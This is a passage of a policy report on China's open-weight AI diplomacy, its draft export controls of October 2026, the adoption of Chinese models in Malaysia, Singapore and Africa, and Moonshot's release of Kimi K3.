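- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of states, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies;
- an AI-based weather-warning system for 30 countries.

These commitments are modest. Sheehan reads the 5,000 places as 5,000 people, or about a thousand a year for the whole developing world.

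WAICO was founded at the same conference. Chatham House places all 29 founding members in the Global South, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa, and reports that a Chinese official privately said Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the lender China launched more than a decade ago to finance projects in developing countries. WAICO's members already had the open models, while a development bank takes years to pay out.

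Open models help China promote WAICO, but they give governments little reason to join, because non-members can download the same files. Beijing needs to offer members something else if it wants their loyalty.

### What Beijing stands to gain

Some Chinese scholars discuss influence more frankly than officials do. Cheung and Wang quote an article that Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, co-wrote in June 2026. It predicts that countries adopting Chinese open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". It recommends this approach, "using technology to carry rules", as more durable than promoting rules alone. Capelouto notes that Chinese companies have already helped shape UN standards on facial recognition, and that Beijing led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving.

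The argument is weaker for open weights than for cameras or cars because users can change the model. Samm Sacks, a China analyst whom Capelouto cites, points out that users can alter a model's content restrictions, and that some Chinese models already answer questions abroad that they might not answer in China. File formats, software tools and chips are more likely to carry Chinese standards because adopters have less reason to change them.

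Beijing also has economic reasons to support openness. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it on their own machines. It also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to a widely used model, which matters because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia, the American market leader.

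Cheung and Wang add a domestic security reason for China to support open models. They argue that open weights give its ministries, banks and army the same independence that attracts other governments to sovereign AI. This explains why the state wants to have the weights, but not why it would want everyone else to have them, since a Chinese developer could give its weights to the government without publishing them.

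Chinese companies have their own reasons to release open models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from it. He also said that a Chinese company could not enter the American market with a closed service, since "people just don't accept your API". On this account, Chinese labs need openness to be trusted, and would release open models whether or not Beijing had a foreign policy for AI.

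Capelouto quotes Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter *High Capacity*, as saying that China's AI diplomacy efforts "don't have much substance", and reports his view that China's moves matter as symbols. Sheehan also expects less follow-through than on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, because the economy has slowed and government revenue has shrunk. Many of the officials Capelouto met in Geneva were wary of models with undisclosed training data and a Beijing-friendly slant on subjects such as Taiwan.

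Chan's criticism applies better to the government's programme than to the models. The promised training places and centres are small in scale or undefined, but millions of people can use a free model at no cost to the Chinese government. The state therefore gets diplomatic credit for releases that companies decide on and pay for, and it can benefit from openness without having to examine a model.

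A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese partnerships of this kind turn into dependency. An analysis on the site Lawfare cites Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over a telecoms network it could no longer do without. Ministries can change models within months, so this risk applies more to cloud services and data centres than to the models themselves.

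### Reported talks on limiting foreign access

On 7 July 2026, while China was courting ministers in Geneva, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI. The report, which The Straits Times republished as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI attended.

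Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, including models the companies had not yet released. One source said officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not establish whether or when they would take effect. Neither the ministry nor the companies commented.

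The three-tier system often mentioned in reports of these talks came from a roundtable on open-source AI that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court had convened in May, not from the ministry. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed there that the state treat models differently according to their sensitivity.

1. For basic, general-purpose open-source technology, the developer would only have to file a notice with the regulator.
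2. Strategic and frontier technology would come under export controls, and the developer would need to pass a security assessment.
3. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

Reuters described the top tier as models that developers could not release publicly or could offer only for domestic use. A domestic-only model cannot be open-weight in the usual sense, because people in any country can copy weights that are posted online. In practice, top-tier models would be closed, or developers would share the weights privately with approved Chinese users.

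Cheung and Wang believe Beijing is converging on this approach. They point out that Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining similar logic to the public by late July. They also acknowledge that scholars and Party media were still only discussing the system, and that no legislation backed it.

The proposal would fill a gap. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) observed in July that no existing Chinese rule gave regulators a standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could have it. Webster is certain that the government can stop a company from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise. Both can be right, because officials can stop a release by calling the company, but only if they already know that the model is dangerous, and they had no routine procedure for finding out.

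### Development and security in unresolved balance

Webster argues that Xi's speech ten days later did not commit China to open models whatever the risk, though some readers took it as an answer to the Reuters report and concluded that it did. Xi paired openness with control, as Chinese officials have done for years. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson did so again in October 2026 when answering reporters' questions about new draft export controls.

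| Official text | On open source | On security |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Encourages open-source AI, in one line | Calls for AI to remain under human control |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | "prevent abuses and malicious use" and keep AI "always under human control" |
| Commerce Ministry, October 2026 | Encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" | Ensure that AI technology is "secure and controllable" |

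Webster connects the pairing of development and security to a 2014 statement in which Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. A 2023 regulation on generative AI also requires "equal emphasis on development and security". The government knows that the two can conflict but insists on both, so it has embraced open models without deciding how much risk it will accept from them.

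Beijing's promise of "open source and openness" leaves room for a change of course. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that the phrase can refer to data sets, software, research or chip designs as well as to models, so Beijing could keep its promise and still withhold a frontier model. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the conference called an open-source ecosystem "an important path to the inclusive development of AI" but also included a request that governments respect companies' own choices. Sheehan, who had expected a stronger endorsement if the policy were fixed, notes that Xi ended with a proverb about adapting to changing circumstances and a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

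In Chinese policy, "loss of control" can mean AI escaping human control, the state losing control of a technology, or an industrial system going wrong. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A Chinese official and a Western safety researcher can therefore use the same sentence and mean different dangers.

Since the Chinese state could have prevented the release of models such as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He discusses four developments that might change their minds.

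- Dissidents might use an open model to organise against the Communist Party. Webster thinks this an unlikely trigger, because identity checks and surveillance would expose any attempt to reach large numbers of people, and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.
- Attackers might use a Chinese model against Chinese computer systems. Webster finds this entirely possible, but a capable model would not be enough. There would also have to be a group with the skill, the computing power and the motive to attack China that existing tools had so far held back.
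- Someone might use a model to help develop a biological or chemical weapon. Even a laboratory demonstration could alarm leaders, though they might respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train models to refuse, and leave open release alone.
- A serious AI incident might occur in the United States first. Leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones, so officials may expect a warning and time to block the next release.

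Two of these arguments are weaker than they seem when applied to open models. Users can remove an open model's trained refusals, so its safety would depend mostly on filtering the training data. Waiting for an American incident helps only if the danger becomes public within those six months. It does nothing about models people have already downloaded, and the warning period shrinks as Chinese labs catch up.

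A senior engineer at Z.AI gave Cheung and Wang a simpler argument for tolerating open models. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one actor that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable when applied to a hostile state, but less convincing for criminals, who can rent a hosted copy of a large model and do not need to run it at a national scale. The strongest evidence on Beijing's side is a joint British and American government analysis, cited by Webster, which rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as lagging significantly.

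Others expect the balance to become harder to keep. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, thinks China may decide, as the United States has, that some models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that nobody can reliably measure dangerous abilities, so regulators will sometimes allow the release of a dangerous open model, which will then spread worldwide.

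Companies may also close their models without being told to. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster attributes to business reasons, but it published the weights of its top models again with Qwen 3.8. Whether a Chinese model is open or closed is therefore poor evidence of a diplomatic strategy or a security decision.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

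On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to begin registering certain transfers the same day, and that the public had until 15 November to comment. The registration requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

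Under the proposal, companies could not export prohibited technologies at all and would need a licence to export restricted ones. The prohibited list includes technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the prohibited list also covers the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

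According to the ministry's explanation and its other answers that day, what happens to any other model depends heavily on how it goes abroad.

| How a model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website, or as a small version on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| A restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
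| A restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| Publication as open source | Automatic licence, almost immediate |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Under the draft, a company that installs a restricted model for a single foreign bank under contract faces closer review than one that gives the same model to everyone, which is surprising if the main concern is misuse. The ministry described the automatic licence with a phrase that means roughly "export as soon as reported", which leaves officials little time to test anything. The draft no longer applies to the weights once they are public, so the state could intervene only at the filing before publication.

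The arrangement makes more sense as support for open release. Developers keep an easy route to foreign users, and Beijing gains advance notice and a legal basis for refusing permission. Presumably a model on the prohibited list could not use that route, because no licence would be available. But the list relies on terms such as "malicious code generation", which may or may not cover a general-purpose model that happens to write good malware. The developer of such a model would need to know whether it is covered before publishing.

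The draft has levels, like Chen's proposal, but it is milder on the most important point. Chen would have required a security assessment before anyone open-sourced a frontier model, whereas the ministry offers automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights, though so far it adds a licensing step without blocking releases.

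ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to Yuyuan Tantian, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already completed registration by 22 October for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. If they registered under the new rule, the process took no more than six days. That would have left too little time for much independent testing by the government, though the companies may have tested their models thoroughly beforehand.

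In a passage of the ministry's answers published by the business newspaper Yicai, the spokesperson promised more convenience and support for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, sharing technology and writing rules together. This is a step towards what Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted, that China would give members technical help that others would not get. Easier export licences can reward membership in a way that free downloads, which were available to everyone, could not, and they become more valuable as the general rules become stricter. A government that wants leverage over other states may therefore do better to restrict its best models and grant exceptions to friendly states than to release those models openly.

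### Misuse and the protection of technology

Beijing might want control over its models because it fears misuse, or because it wants to keep valuable Chinese technology from rivals. The motive matters for release norms because only the fear of misuse gives the state a reason to test what a model can do.

Several of the year's measures are clearly meant to protect technology. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and in June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The penalties for theft and the limits on funders that officials raised with the companies have the same purpose. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, defended the October draft partly as a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

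The ministry also raised concerns about misuse, saying malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could harm China and humanity in the hands of non-state groups. This worry grew after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software flaws. Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities feared Washington would use Mythos against China. Trivium China sees a risk from China's own models too, since American groups without access to the best American systems could use an open Chinese equivalent to attack Chinese targets, or to attack a third country and leave China to take the blame.

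The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This rule makes sense for protecting an industrial lead, but less sense for preventing misuse. A two-year-old model that could help an amateur make a weapon would remain just as dangerous, although releasing it would add little risk if better models were already public. A state worried mainly about misuse would therefore check what else was available before lifting the control.

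An export catalogue does not affect models that circulate only inside China. Domestic rules cover generative AI services, but with a different emphasis. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative models dealt mainly with "content risks", meaning harmful or forbidden output, and only partly with cybersecurity and tampering.

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, separates technical risks inside AI systems, such as flawed models and poor training data, from risks that arise when people use them. In the passage Sheehan quotes, the second group includes harm from "misuse, abuse, and malicious use of technology", up to "catastrophic risks". Open weights make both kinds harder to manage. The framework is guidance, so it cannot compel a company to hold a model back.

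Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose research has state funding, has come closer to proposing a real stopping rule. Huang wants the government to keep a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. The weapons criterion resembles the thresholds that companies promised at Seoul, but the state would enforce it. The computer systems criterion is very broad. Read literally, it would cover most strong coding models, including many that Chinese labs have already published. Huang's proposal would prevent China from offering the world many of its open models, which may be why the October draft doesn't go nearly as far.

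### The three questions

China's offer to developing countries did not require a risk assessment before a model's release. Individual labs may have tested their models, but until October 2026 the state had no standard procedure for checking them before publication, and the new registration is too quick to check much.

The Chinese state could have stopped a release by informal means, and the draft catalogue would give it formal power over prohibited technologies. That power depends as much on secrecy and commercial value as on danger, and open-source publication gets an automatic licence. Officials may have judged that Chinese models added little risk while better American ones existed. That would explain the light treatment of open releases without any diplomatic motive.

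China came close to saying that it offered open models to gain influence abroad. Xi presented AI cooperation as a public good for developing countries, and Chinese scholars wrote openly about spreading standards through open models. But companies also had strong commercial reasons to publish their models, and the ministry's promise to WAICO members suggests that Beijing can also seek influence by controlling access.

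## What Malaysia, Singapore and African states gain and risk by adopting open models

Countries adopt free models because they want AI that is cheap, that works in their languages and that no foreign government can switch off. Chinese open models have given many of them much of this, but China's political return is harder to find. The clearest case of a great power changing an adopter's behaviour, in Malaysia in 2025, involved American leverage over chips.

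### How widely people use Chinese open models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads. In February 2026, 70% of new adaptations of existing models were based on Chinese ones.

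People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face in the first seven or so months of 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from a Chinese trade body. Alibaba advertises more than 3 billion downloads, a total that includes other sites such as China's ModelScope. Fortune (2026) reported that all 3 billion came within six months, while CCPIT describes the figure as cumulative.

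Lambert and Brand count any request for a model file as a download, so these numbers don't measure how many people use a model. A company whose automated software tests fetch the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a ministry that fetches a model once and serves a million citizens from its own machines adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of downloads, and automated requests inflate their numbers most. The counts also group models by the location of the developer's headquarters, so they don't show which countries the users live in.

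Lambert and Brand defend download counts by arguing that other measures show the same trend. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. But the Chinese lead is weaker among large models. When Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their download targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

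Chatbot use is a separate measure. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimates that use in Africa was two to four times higher than in other regions. Euronews (2026) lists Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger among the African countries where DeepSeek did well. Microsoft sells competing products and bases its estimates on data collected by its own software.

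DeepSeek's free app doesn't give users the independence that downloading the weights does. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, and that few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI at all. DeepSeek's market shares therefore reflect phone sales and American restrictions as well as the appeal of an open model.

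### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a "sovereign" AI system that ran a DeepSeek model on Huawei's Ascend chips. She called it a "national declaration", Domino Theory reports, and said in her prepared remarks that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. The system was small, a single server with eight Ascend processors in a cloud run by the Malaysian company Skyvast, according to Developing Telecoms.

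After the announcement, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning Chinese chips and models together. Teo's office retracted her remarks on Huawei about a day after she made them, without explanation, according to *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. By 21 May the trade ministry was describing the project as a private initiative outside any agreement between governments, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had called Malaysia "fiercely independent". Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, reports that Huawei denied having sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The denial is hard to reconcile with the server at the launch, unless a third party supplied its processors.

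The United States had considerable leverage. Oracle and other American companies were planning large data centres in Malaysia and wanted to use Nvidia's best chips in them. The Trump administration was withdrawing Biden-era limits on such exports, but Bloomberg reported that the replacement would include controls on countries suspected of passing chips to China, including Malaysia. The week before Teo's speech, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, though it later removed that phrase. Teo's office gave no reason for the reversal, so the evidence that American pressure caused it is limited to these circumstances and the timing.

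China had less to bargain with. On 21 May its commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped implement the American measures. But DeepSeek's weights were already public, so Beijing could not threaten to withhold them. Its stronger offer was money. In 2025 the provincial government of Guangxi, in southern China, put 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into a joint AI centre near Kuala Lumpur, The Wire China reports.

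Malaysia had some leverage of its own because the United States and China both wanted its market. Sacks used Teo's announcement to justify lifting the Biden-era limits, which had restricted chip sales to Malaysia. A country that might buy from Huawei can expect a better offer from the United States, as long as it doesn't go through with the purchase.

Chinese models remained in use in Malaysia after the retraction. In August 2025 the deputy prime minister launched NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users. Zetrix, Guangxi's Malaysian partner in the AI centre, had developed it with DeepSeek's model. In January 2026, *Zhipu Advances Malaysia's Sovereign AI Initiative* (Pandaily, 2026) reported that the Chinese lab now called Z.AI had announced a national platform running on its open models.

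Malaysia's public AI partnerships went to American companies. Its 2026 budget included RM2 billion for a sovereign AI cloud, according to ISIS Malaysia (2025). The Wire China found that the budget named Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as the main companies for AI infrastructure and education, and no Chinese company. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told the magazine that a formal agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract American attention "in a not-so-positive way". Adopting open weights requires no such agreement, which makes it politically easy but gives China little visible benefit.

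### Singapore's mix of American and Chinese bases

Singapore funds SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network), a family of open models for the region's languages. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, describes it as one of two national language models in a S$70 million programme and says it is not meant to compete at the frontier. AI Singapore, the government-backed developer of SEA-LION, adapts foreign models to avoid the cost of training from scratch.

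In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version of its SEA-LION model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode (2025) reported that Singapore had switched SEA-LION from Meta's models and that Alibaba had helped with the training. Alibaba added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text (a token is a word or part of one), while AI Singapore supplied regional data and evaluated the model.

Singapore has continued to use American models alongside Chinese ones. AI Singapore also built a version of its model on Google's Gemma 3 using Google Cloud's training tools, as Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes. When version 4.5 came out in May 2026, Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced that it used both Qwen 3.6 and Google's Gemma 4. Using both keeps the team familiar with two suppliers' models, so a cut-off by either would disrupt its work less.

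Singaporean companies also hedge, though some choose Chinese cloud services to save money. Alvin Yap, who runs the start-up Alteredverse, told The Wire China that he estimated half of the country's AI developers were testing both Chinese and Western models, while the other half used only Western ones. Alteredverse says it has cut costs by 70–80% by using Alibaba's servers. Those savings could make it more dependent on Alibaba than using Qwen does, since it can run Qwen anywhere.

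### African developers and officials

African developers often choose Chinese models for practical reasons. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that these developers are using what China offers without favouring China, and might switch if American companies offered competitive products.

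Munga's best example is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and fit on phones. Developers can also train them for speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. The team switched because Gemma, which is also free, suited its users better, and diplomacy played no visible part in the decision.

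Tanzania is a useful test of whether older dependence on China carries over to AI, because Chinese firms built its national fibre network with Chinese state loans. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT Commission, nevertheless told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". He is developing a sovereign model that local start-ups can use with either American or Chinese models. The director of Cameroon's government IT agency described a pilot that gives civil servants a small model, which the agency trained on government data and runs on an IBM mainframe.

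These accounts come from two officials Capelouto met at a conference, so they may not represent the whole continent. A wider study of agriculture, *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*, found a similar pattern, with governments drawing on American start-ups and technical innovation while using Chinese infrastructure, training and applied research.

### The comparison with Huawei's telecom equipment

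Telecoms is the most likely precedent for how free models could produce leverage. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, describes how Chinese state lenders financed Huawei's customers on terms that commercial rivals could not match. Countries bought the equipment and then found it very hard to remove. The United States first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of its rural networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished six years later. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy, and concludes that China's power came from the dependence itself.

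The comparison with telecoms does not hold for the weights, because an adopter can copy a model, run it on its own machines and keep it forever, whereas a telecoms operator depends on its supplier for parts and upgrades. The pricing is also reversed. Telecoms equipment was expensive and came with almost free credit, while the weights are free and the supplier earns its money from the products around them.

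Sharma thinks the comparison holds for those products and for future models. The table lists each source of dependence alongside what adopters have done about it.

| What the adopter relies on | How it could create dependence | What limits it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weights it has already downloaded | It cannot, because the adopter owns a copy | No limit needed |
| The next release | The supplier can delay, close or charge for it | SEA-LION's and Sunflower's developers have used both Chinese and American bases |
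| Chips | Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on launch day | Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days |
| Cloud services | An adopter's data and applications sit on the supplier's machines | Malaysia is paying for its own cloud, and many African projects use American ones |
| Trained staff | Huawei has promised training to 300,000 Pakistanis and to 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa | American companies run similar programmes |

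The right-hand column is strongest for models and chips. It is weaker for cloud services, because swapping one American or Chinese cloud for another still leaves the adopter dependent on a foreign company. SEA-LION and Sunflower are also easy cases because skilled teams built them, and a team whose regular work is adapting models can change the base model with little disruption. A tax office that has tested hundreds of procedures on one model would have far more to redo.

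Sharma suggests watching whether adopters stop mixing models from both countries. Governments still mix them, but developers as a whole are concentrating on one supplier. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen was the base for 69% of new adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. If that continues, the engineers ministries hire may know only Qwen's tools.

Adopters have a good reason to keep two suppliers, since Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 and Beijing has discussed limits of its own. A country that relies entirely on either supplier is exposed to decisions it has no say in.

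### Has openness bought influence?

In a talk reported by Gardels in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, compared models to Hollywood films, because a model's answer about Tiananmen Square in 1989 reflects the values of the country that made it. Ng also argued that the American cut-off in June 2026 pushed governments towards open weights, which nobody can take back.

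NurAI is the best evidence for Ng's first argument. Its developer, Zetrix, substantially modified a DeepSeek model with advice from Islamic scholars, and markets the result to government agencies that want to follow Sharia. When The Wire China asked NurAI about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, its answers matched Beijing's justifications for its policies there. This slant most likely came from the DeepSeek model, although Zetrix's own choices may have contributed. Users can remove such a slant, but only if they look for it and want to change it.

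There is much less evidence that using a country's models leads to political support for it. South Korea, an American ally, is among the heaviest users of Chinese models but has not aligned with China diplomatically as a result. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Korean study of 1,845 models that local developers published between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, up from 1.2% in 2023, and American models for 35.9%.

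Indonesia is close to the opposite case. It is a founding member of WAICO, but Chinese models are little used there. An Indonesian researcher who worked with students at ten universities told The Wire China that none of the students used Qwen or DeepSeek daily. A local partner of Huawei's cloud business had 60 to 80 clients, and ten of them had shown interest in AI models. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but in these two, adopting Chinese models and aligning with China do not go together.

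Malaysia also joined WAICO in July 2026. This was a weak concession to Beijing, since Malaysia kept its American partnerships, though one could argue that Chinese AI had brought the two countries closer. Open models have so far given China a large audience, some influence over what models tell their users, and possibly a head start in selling cloud services. None of the countries discussed here has visibly given up a policy to keep its access to free weights.

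### What adopters ask about safety and bias

Governments that adopt open models ask mostly about control of data, local languages and political slant. A regional declaration quoted by Fulcrum, a site on Southeast Asian affairs, treats ownership of model creation as necessary for models to reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values". Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that uses a DeepSeek-based assistant to study semiconductor policy and might absorb Beijing's view of Taiwan's chip industry without noticing. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, but these restrictions came after its release and protect the countries' own data.

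Few of these concerns involve misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. When Malaysia's trade ministry distanced itself from the Huawei project, it said AI infrastructure initiatives must undergo "legal, operational and reputational due diligence", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The ministry did not mention testing the model.

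Singapore has the skills to test models. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the documentation for its Qwen-based SEA-LION v4.5, reports tests of language skills, cultural knowledge and the detection of toxic text. It also states that the model "has not been aligned for safety", that the developers did not test its resistance to adversarial prompts, and that users should do their own safety training. Featherless' *Gemma-SEA-Guard-12B-2602* (2025) describes a separate AI Singapore filter that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe in Southeast Asian languages, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

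The added danger is probably small, because Alibaba had already published the Qwen model this version is based on. But a state-funded body has published an adapted model and left the safety work to its users. Adopting countries are therefore also releasing models, and the checks on the original may not cover what they add.

There is no public sign that Malaysia, Singapore, Tanzania or Cameroon has made pre-release testing for misuse a condition of adopting a model. One reason is that a government downloading free weights signs no contract in which to set conditions. Another is that misuse would harm people everywhere, while a model that is biased or leaks data harms the adopter directly. Many countries also lack the specialists to judge a developer's tests. Governments would have more bargaining power when negotiating for technical support or cloud services, as Singapore did with Alibaba,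 and could ask for the test results then.

### The three questions

The adopters did not assess the risk of misuse before the original models came out, and relied on whatever checks the developers had made. AI Singapore tested its own version for language skills but not for resistance to attack.

No adopter had a rule that would have stopped a release because of a test result. Malaysia withdrew its support for a project within a day, but it did so because of Huawei's chips and relations with Washington, and the DeepSeek model stayed available.

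The adopters said they wanted openness for reasons of cost, control and local languages. Teo presented Malaysia's system as a product of cooperation with China, but influence abroad was mainly the suppliers' goal, and they have gained little politically so far.

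## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: a Chinese lab's release decisions in 2026

Governments that adopt open models mostly rely on whatever checks the developer made before release, so those checks matter well beyond the developer's country. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, published two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. It launched K3 in July without test results for dangerous abilities. Before publishing K3.1 Pro in the autumn, it removed cyberattack material from the training data and reported how much difference that made.

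### How Moonshot released K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. People could use the model immediately through Moonshot's apps and API. The company said it was settling technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers and would release the weights by 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). It met that deadline. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *27th July 2026* (2026), which also compares the licences, that the files came to 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run.

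The eleven-day wait worked like a very short staged release, although Moonshot gave engineering reasons for it. Outsiders could test the hosted model before anyone could download the weights, and the British and American testing institutes did.

Moonshot said little about misuse. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, noted at launch that K3 had no system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran. Moonshot released a detailed technical report with the weights (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model card, the page that accompanies the download, gives results on 45 benchmarks, none of which is a safety evaluation.

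One footnote to that card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, does touch on the subject by disclosing how often rival models' safeguards interfered with one of the company's coding benchmarks, which includes cybersecurity tasks. It presents those safeguards only as a handicap to the rivals' coding scores. Out of 80 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to a weaker model on 13, while 10 triggered the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

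The card explains the open release as "making frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". The licence suggests commercial aims as well. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that anyone may use, modify and redistribute K3, but larger businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. It also reports that products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding. The earlier K2 licence required only branding, for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

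These conditions don't apply to internal use. A foreign ministry could therefore run K3 for its own staff without any agreement, but a public chatbot for citizens would probably not count as internal. Moonshot could require hosting businesses, in its agreements with them, to watch for abuse, but the terms TechInformed describes include no such requirement.

The Beijing Municipal Government promoted K3 on the city's English-language website in an article titled *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The article is evidence that the state valued the publicity, but not that it chose the date or asked for the release.

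### What the British and American institutes found

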